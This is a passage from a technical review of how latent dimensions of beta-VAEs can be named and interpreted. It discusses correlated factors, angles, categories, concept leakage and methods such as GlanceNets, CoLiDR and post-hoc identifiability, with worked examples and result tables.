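where $k$ runs over latent dimensions and $j$ over features. The first penalty counts every coefficient. The second counts only the largest one for each feature. A feature with a coefficient of 0.5 in five dimensions costs 2.5λ_D in D but only 0.5λ_B in B, so features that many dimensions share tend to go into B. D keeps the features that distinguish one dimension from another, and Lang and colleagues take the descriptions from D. They recommend the traversal method as the default, since the regression is slow with many features and captures only linear relations.

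### Combining several runs

Because a single run can be a fluke, Lang and colleagues train each model several times, usually ten, and average the tables. They first have to undo the changes in numbering:

1. In each run, split the dimensions into informative and uninformative ones by their KL divergence.
2. Take the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference.
3. In every other run, find the dimension whose row in the table correlates most strongly with a row of the reference, pair the two, and repeat with the rest until no correlation exceeds a threshold.
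4. Renumber the paired dimensions to match the reference, pair any leftovers at random, and average.

Pairing the leftover dimensions at random is a weakness because, if a dimension appears in only half of the runs, the average mixes it with unrelated ones, and the final table does not show this. Listing the number of runs with a match next to each name would help.

Lang and colleagues applied the tools to a VAE that combines a capacity target with a penalty on total correlation. On a table of white wines, one dimension was associated with fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, which makes "acidity" a natural name. Another was associated with density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. They describe these as characteristics related to flavour, which is a much looser description. For statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, they interpret one dimension as match intensity and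 attacking activity and another as scoring-related attacking outcomes. I would not rely on the difference between those two names, because goals scored contributed strongly to both dimensions and the model had trained on only 102 rows.

For images, the features are pixels, so the table becomes a heat map of where the picture changes. For CelebA, these maps can show that a dimension affects the area around the face, but someone has to look at the decoded pictures to tell whether the hair style or the background is changing.

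Lang and colleagues summarise a table in one number, an index that is high when different dimensions match different features. The index was about 0.9 for their model on synthetic tables but only 0.12 on CelebA and 0.18 on MNIST. They say it rises and falls with the established disentanglement scores, but the agreement is loose. On one synthetic table, for example, the β-VAE ranked last of six models on the traversal-based index for known factors but third on the FactorVAE score.

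### Explaining decisions with named dimensions

People may want names for dimensions to understand why a model classified an image as it did. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) explains a classification by turning the image step by step into an example of another class, ideally changing one concept at a time. This works only if each dimension controls a single concept, so the method trains for that directly.

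*Using a Beta-VAE to Encode Human-Readable Concepts* first trains a network, the change discriminator, to distinguish pairs of images that differ in exactly one concept from pairs that differ in none or several. While training the VAE, the paper constructs two codes that differ in a single dimension, decodes both, and adjusts the VAE until the change discriminator classifies the resulting images as differing in exactly one concept. A second discriminator checks that the images look real, because the VAE could otherwise satisfy the change discriminator with meaningless changes.

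The pairs used for supervision show what counts as one change, without anyone having to name it. Poels and Menkovski evaluate the explanations on synthetic images of line drawings, where they know which lines define each class. This is a good test of whether each step changes the intended concept, but it does not measure whether a person looking at the steps would describe the change in the same way.

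## Concepts that a single independent dimension cannot represent

Tall people tend to have long feet, but height and foot length are separate concepts, and we can easily imagine a tall person with small feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) uses this pair to illustrate a problem that dSprites and similar datasets don't reveal, because every factor in them varies independently of the others.

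### Two correlated traits

Suppose height $h$ and foot length $f$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Each trait changes its own pixels, and one unit of either changes the image by the same amount. Two independent latent dimensions cannot hold these traits separately, but they can hold the normalised sum and difference:

$$u=\frac{h+f}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{h-f}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

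The variance of $u$ is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the variance of $v$ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Raising either one makes the person taller, but raising $u$ makes the feet longer and raising $v$ makes them shorter, so neither dimension represents height or foot length alone.

The loss is lower when the code stores $u$ and $v$ than when it stores the traits in separate dimensions. With β = 1 and the decoder noise of the earlier linear example (a variance of 0.1), storing the traits separately takes 2.30 nats per image, while storing $u$ and $v$ takes 1.79 nats for the same reconstruction error. The 0.51-nat difference is the total correlation of the two traits.

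Some independent codes are closer to the traits. Rescaling $u$ and $v$ to variance 1 and rotating them by 45 degrees gives two dimensions, each with a correlation of 0.89 with one trait and 0.45 with the other. But the variances of $u$ and $v$ are in the ratio 9 to 1, so under a diagonal posterior this rotation also carries a penalty of 0.51 nats. The independent prior and the diagonal posterior together help to separate the factors of dSprites, but here both favour the sum and the difference.

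As β increases, the difference $v$ becomes inactive at β = 2, while $u$ remains active until β = 18. At β = 4, someone with a height of 1.5 and a foot length of −1.5 has $u=0$, so the decoder produces a person of average height and foot length. Overall accuracy would barely reveal this error, because the exact value of $u$ explains 90% of the variance in height.

### Training on correlated data

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the true factors are dependent and the prior has independent dimensions, a model that matches the data distribution exactly cannot have one factor per dimension. This is worse than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, under which disentangled and mixed codes have the same likelihood. With correlated factors, the disentangled code has a lower likelihood, because its decoder would generate combinations that don't occur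 in the data.

To see how much this matters in practice, they resampled three image datasets so that one pair of factors fell in a diagonal band. The width of the band was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range. For continuous factors, these widths correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. On each dataset and at each width, they trained 180 VAEs (six methods, six settings and five seeds) and scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the code. A higher score means more mixing:

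| Pair of factors | Width 0.2 | Width 0.4 | Width 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
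| MPI3D, median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, where the factors are harder to separate even without a correlation. In the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI score of the 180 at the narrowest width, one dimension changed size and orientation together along the band, and another changed them in opposite directions across it, as $u$ and $v$ do. An overall score can hide this problem because only one of the fifteen pairs of factors is correlated.

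The mixing also affects fairness. If one of the two factors is a protected attribute, such as sex, predictions of the other factor depend more on that attribute as the correlation grows.

A code that follows the correlation can be useful for some purposes because it is shorter and its samples look like the training data. Träuble and colleagues want separate dimensions because the correlation may change. For example, a model trained on adults of one sex and age group may later be used to describe children.

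### Labels and pairs as remedies

Their least demanding remedy needs a few labels after training. It finds the two latent dimensions that matter most for the correlated factors, fits a linear regression from these dimensions to the labels, and replaces the dimensions with the regression's predictions. In the example, it would recover height as $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. On Shapes3D, 100 labels lowered the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the narrowest width, and 10,000 lowered it to 0.15.

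The regression cannot restore a dimension that has become inactive, so it would not work in the example at β = 4. Träuble and colleagues report that it also fails when the correlated factors do not have two dimensions that encode only them, or when a factor has no natural order. A nonlinear regression can help in those cases.

Träuble and colleagues got better results by training β-VAEs on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labels for which factor differed. The method estimates which latent dimensions differ between the two images and averages the encoder's outputs in the others, so both images share those values. These models often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. This is a strong result because the pairs preserved the correlation. When one of the two correlated factors changed, its new value came from the range usual for the other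 factor's value.

### Angles

Rotation is hard to represent with a single dimension, even when rotation is independent of everything else. Angles form a circle, with 359 degrees next to 1 degree, but a latent dimension is a line. Some nearly identical images must therefore get codes that are far apart.

A model can avoid the break by storing the cosine and sine of the angle in two dimensions. On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that the two dimensions for rotation resembled such a pair.

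If all angles are equally common, the sine and cosine are uncorrelated but not independent, because their squares add up to 1. The codes form a ring, which the Gaussian prior fits badly. With an encoder noise of σ = 0.1 and a variance of 1 in each dimension, the KL penalty is 4.6 nats per image, but the ring carries only about 3.1 nats of information about the angle. A single dimension could carry the same information with a penalty about 1.5 nats lower if the code could jump from one end of its range to the other where the circle is cut. The KL penalty therefore does not explain why the model uses two dimensions. It more likely uses two because sudden jumps are hard for neural networks to learn.

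Neither dimension has a meaning on its own, because the ring's orientation, and therefore the angle at which each dimension is largest, can differ between training runs. An ordinary traversal, which changes one dimension while the other stays at zero, is also misleading because it cuts across the middle of the ring, where no training images are encoded. To show the concept, both dimensions have to change together so that the code moves around the ring.

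The waves in the rotation dimensions repeated each time the shape looked the same again, which took a full turn for the heart, half a turn for the ellipse and a quarter turn for the square. A quarter of the way around the ring means 90 degrees for a heart, 45 for an ellipse and 22.5 for a square, so one must know the shape to read the angle. The dSprites labels give the square 40 rotations, but only about ten look different, so no code learned from the images can fully predict this label.

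### Categories

The three shapes in dSprites have no natural order, but a single latent dimension has to order them, for example as square, ellipse, heart. Another training run might put the heart in the middle.

The main obstacle to storing categories this way is reading the dimension, not the KL penalty. Suppose the three shapes form clusters along one dimension, with the ellipse in the middle and neighbouring clusters four noise standard deviations apart. The KL penalty is then about 1.23 nats, only slightly more than the ln 3 = 1.10 nats needed to identify the shape. But positions between the clusters correspond to no shape, so the decoder may draw a blend there, and no single threshold separates the ellipse from the other two shapes.

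A common alternative gives each category its own dimension, which is 1 for images in that category and 0 for the rest. These dimensions are easy to name but cannot be independent, because an image with a 1 in the heart dimension must have a 0 in the square dimension. With three equally common shapes, any two of these dimensions have a correlation of −0.5.

### Small details

Some concepts matter to people but change few pixels. If a scar changes 20 pixels and the lighting changes 2,000 by the same amount, the scar disappears from the code at a β one hundred times smaller than the lighting does, because the threshold in the linear example is proportional to variance. A doctor may care only about the scar, but the loss doesn't measure that. Higgins and colleagues report a milder example from CelebA, where the β-VAE did not cleanly separate the presence of sunglasses, although InfoGAN sometimes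 did.

A small network can also prevent a β-VAE from capturing every factor. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, trained β-VAEs on detailed images of a robot finger moving a cube. With the small network that most earlier studies had used, none of their models captured all seven factors. The hardest were the cube's rotation and the angle of the finger's lower joint, which have little effect on the image. With a much deeper network of 16.3 million parameters and β between 1 and 4, most models captured everything in the scene.

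### Concepts made of several factors

Many everyday concepts depend on more than one generative factor, as *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) points out. "Black hair" involves a colour and a part of the head, and "black beard" shares the colour but not the part. If each concept had its own independent dimension, the code could not represent the colour they share.

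Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, therefore add a layer that builds concepts out of latent dimensions. A β-VAE first produces the latent vector. A small network $a_j$ then transforms each dimension $z_j$ on its own, and a weighted sum gives the score of concept $i$:

$$c_i=b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j(z_j).$$

The model learns the concept scores from labels, and a linear classifier predicts the final class from those scores. A second set of networks is trained to reconstruct the latent vector from the concepts, and a sparsity penalty on the transformed dimensions makes each concept depend on only a few of them.

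Because the score is a sum of separate terms for each dimension, one can see how much each dimension contributes to a concept. But such a sum cannot represent concepts that depend on how two dimensions relate. For example, "the object has the same colour as the wall" cannot be expressed by adding a term for the object's colour to a term for the wall's colour.

Sinha and colleagues compared CoLiDR with a concept bottleneck model, which has no VAE. The table gives the accuracy on the final task in per cent:

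| Dataset | Concept bottleneck | CoLiDR, β = 1 | CoLiDR, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Shapes3D | 91.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 53.1 | 51.5 | 52.1 |

The paper claims better results than the bottleneck model on three of the four datasets, but the two models tie on one of those, CelebA, and the leads on the other two are small. Errors in predicting the concepts were also similar, except on the animal photographs, where the bottleneck model had the lower error (0.33 against 0.36). Tuning β changed the results by less than one percentage point.

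The stronger evidence for CoLiDR is that its dimensions respond to the right part of the image. Sinha and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced the two most important dimensions for each CelebA concept. They then measured how well these maps overlapped with reference regions, dividing the shared area by the total area the two covered. The average overlap was 0.63, against 0.24 for the bottleneck model. This does not show that the dimensions encode the right property, because different properties, such as hair colour and hair style, can occupy the same pixels.

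CoLiDR trains all its parts together, so the concept labels can also shape the latent dimensions. Its results therefore do not show that an unsupervised β-VAE supplies suitable building blocks for concepts.

### Leakage

A dimension can predict its concept well and also carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call concept leakage. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) discusses an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who trained a model on images of the digits 4 and 5, with one labelled dimension for each. They then gave the model images of only the other eight digits. A classifier using only the "4" and "5" dimensions could tell odd digits from even ones clearly better than chance.

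More labels for 4 and 5 do not fix this. Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to a change in the data, in which some factors that were fixed during training vary afterwards. If those factors are statistically related to the labelled ones, a dimension that encodes a labelled factor more accurately can also reveal more about the unlabelled ones. The height example is a simple case of this relation, since even a perfect height dimension explains 64% of the variance in foot length, and removing that information would make the dimension encode height less accurately.

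### Alignment with concepts

Marconato and colleagues propose a definition of when a named dimension is interpretable. They assume that people understand some of the generative factors, and call a set of latent dimensions aligned with these factors if two conditions hold:

- **Disentanglement:** each factor has a dimension of its own, and fixing the factor fixes that dimension whatever the other factors do.
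- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, its dimension always moves in the same direction.

Several dimensions may follow the same factor, so redundancy is allowed. The definition is stricter than disentanglement alone. A dimension that stores how far an object's size is from the average depends only on size, but it gives very small and very large objects the same value, so it is not aligned. The cosine of an angle fails for the same reason, and the sum of height and foot length fails the disentanglement condition. (The monotonicity condition is optional in some applications.)

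GlanceNets aim for alignment with a modified β-VAE. Some latent dimensions are reserved for labelled concepts and are the only ones the classifier sees. The others help with reconstruction. Each class has its own prior, so the KL term compares the encoder's output with the prior for the image's class $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)+\log p(y|z_J)\right]+\beta\,D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|y))+\gamma\,\Omega(z,g).$$

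Here $z_J$ are the concept dimensions, and Ω penalises differences between them and the concept labels $g$ on the labelled images. The labels determine which dimension stands for which concept, so no one has to name the dimensions afterwards. A categorical concept gets one dimension for each of its values.

In tests on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images, GlanceNets were better aligned than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, and accuracy was comparable in 14. With labels for only 1% of the images, both methods aligned well on dSprites and MPI3D, but neither did on CelebA, which does not contain every combination of factors.

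To prevent leakage, a GlanceNet also rejects unfamiliar images, which are those it reconstructs poorly or whose codes are far from the centre of every class. The thresholds are set to accept about 95% of the training images. In the odd-or-even experiment, leakage is measured from 0% (the classifier is at chance) to 100% (it is always right). Leakage was about 28% for the bottleneck model and 2% for the GlanceNet, which rejected about 85% of the test images and guessed on those.

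Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet leaked about 30%. In a second experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on dSprites images with the shape almost fixed in place, then tested whether the code revealed the shape's position once it moved. The bottleneck model leaked 80%, the GlanceNet without rejection 98%, and the full GlanceNet almost nothing. Rejection is a sensible safeguard, but it only prevents the use of the leaked information, which remains in the dimensions. Better alignment on familiar images evidently does not reduce leakage by itself.

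### Finding concepts after training

If a trained code mixes the concepts but still contains them, one could search it without labels for directions that separate them. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a search is guaranteed to succeed. It assumes that the code $e$ is an invertible linear mixture of the true components, and looks for a matrix $M$ such that $Me$ recovers them up to order and scale.

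Two classical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, are guaranteed to recover the underlying components only under conditions that correlated traits violate. Principal component analysis requires components that are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie at right angles in the code, while independent component analysis requires components that are statistically independent.

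Leemann and colleagues therefore identify components by their effects on the image instead of their distribution. Their disjoint-mechanisms criterion assumes that each component changes different pixels in any given image, and that the encoder ignores pixel changes that no component could cause. The method searches for directions whose gradients with respect to the pixels do not overlap. In the example with height and foot length, the pixels of both traits influence $u$ and $v$, but only those of height influence $u+v$. The criterion therefore recovers the traits regardless of their correlation, provided both dimensions are still active.

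A weaker criterion only requires the components' effects to be orthogonal, which allows them to share pixels. It works only if the relative strength of the effects differs between at least two images. In the example the strengths are always equal, so $u$ and $v$ also have orthogonal effects, and the criterion cannot distinguish them from the traits.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on VAEs trained on Shapes3D with one correlated pair of factors. They used a band of width 0.4. The DCI scores for the β-VAE were:

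| Correlated pair | β-VAE | With PCA | With ICA | Orthogonal effects | Disjoint effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and background colour | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Orientation and background colour | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Orientation and size | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The gain is clear for two of the pairs but within the margin of error for orientation and background colour. Across four kinds of VAE, one of the two new methods scored best in 11 of 12 cases.

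With Gaussian factors, the β-VAE's score began to fall once the correlation of one pair exceeded 0.5. Up to a correlation of 0.85, the new methods scored about 0.145 higher than the β-VAE. Beyond that they lost their advantage, possibly because the β-VAE had merged the two factors. If the code no longer represented the difference between them, no choice of directions could recover it.

Leemann and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of bird photographs. One direction it found ran from black birds to white ones. These photographs have no list of true factors, so the result shows that the directions can be meaningful but not that they match the true factors. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet their assumptions exactly.

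### Dependent factors without labels

Simon and colleagues' 2026 theorem also covers correlated traits if their effects are orthogonal and every combination of values within their ranges can occur. If height and foot length meet these conditions, the theorem selects the traits even when their effects are equally strong. It rules out $u$ and $v$ because the possible values of $v$ depend on $u$.

A β-VAE cannot make full use of this result, because its prior treats the dimensions as independent. In their experiments with dependent factors, Simon and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with one learned with the rest of the model.

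The condition that all combinations occur may also be hard to satisfy. In the narrowest band that Träuble and colleagues used, the most extreme combination is about four millionths as likely as one on the diagonal, so few training sets would contain it. Other combinations are physically impossible, such as a robot's finger being inside the cube it is pushing.

### Robot images

Dittadi and colleagues included this kind of restriction in their robot images. Their seven factors allow about 1.52 billion feasible scenes, and the dataset contains one million of them. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs fully separated the factors, and 29% of these had a DCI score above 99%. Because separate dimensions let a user change each factor freely, traversals of the best models included physically impossible scenes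 in which the fingertip passed through the cube or the floor.

Moving from simulated images to photographs is also difficult. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, introduced the MPI3D images, which show the same objects on a robot arm in photographs, realistic renderings and simple renderings. They trained 270 models using six VAE methods. Encoders trained on either kind of rendering had much lower MIG scores on the photographs than encoders trained on photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar drop for the β-TCVAE. Its FactorVAE score was 0.58 when training and test images were of the same kind, 0.36 when it was trained on renderings and tested on photographs, and 0.34 in the other direction.

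The choice of method and settings transferred better than the encoders did. The method and settings that did best on realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and those that did best on simple renderings did so 78% of the time. These rates are higher than the 55% to 59% that Locatello and colleagues found between unrelated datasets, probably because all three versions of MPI3D have the same factors. With three seeds per setting, the difference between 72% and 78% may be due to chance.

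Dittadi and colleagues also tested predictors that read the factors from the code. They trained the predictors on some cube colours and tested them on others, or on photographs of the real robot. They report that disentanglement was a good indicator of how well the predictors performed under such changes. One plausible reason is that when colour has its own dimension, a predictor of the cube's position can ignore that dimension, so a new colour does not affect its prediction. This explanation assumes that the encoder handles the new colour correctly.

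### Unfamiliar combinations

Researchers originally hoped, among other things, that a model that encodes size and shape separately would handle combinations of the two that were missing from its training data, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Some models can reconstruct combinations of features that were absent from their training data. The model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely redrew large objects at orientations they never had in training, even though its code mixed size and orientation. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a VAE with a more structured loss could reconstruct kinds of handwritten digits left out of its training, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s.

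In 2021, Montero and colleagues studied three classes of VAE. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that they found disentanglement did not improve generalisation, and that they suspect it is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. Their images were synthetic, so medical scans are likely to be harder.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether models could classify combinations of shape and size that were missing from training. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, although the same models did well on randomly selected unseen images. A linear classifier did even worse, which suggests that the problem was not just an overly flexible classifier learning false patterns.

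The successful reconstructions mostly involve factors that vary gradually, such as size, angle and stroke thickness, where the model can extend a trend, but shape has no such trend. An encoder trained only on large hearts and small squares must infer both shape and size from an image of a small heart, and having a separate dimension for each does not guarantee that it infers either correctly.
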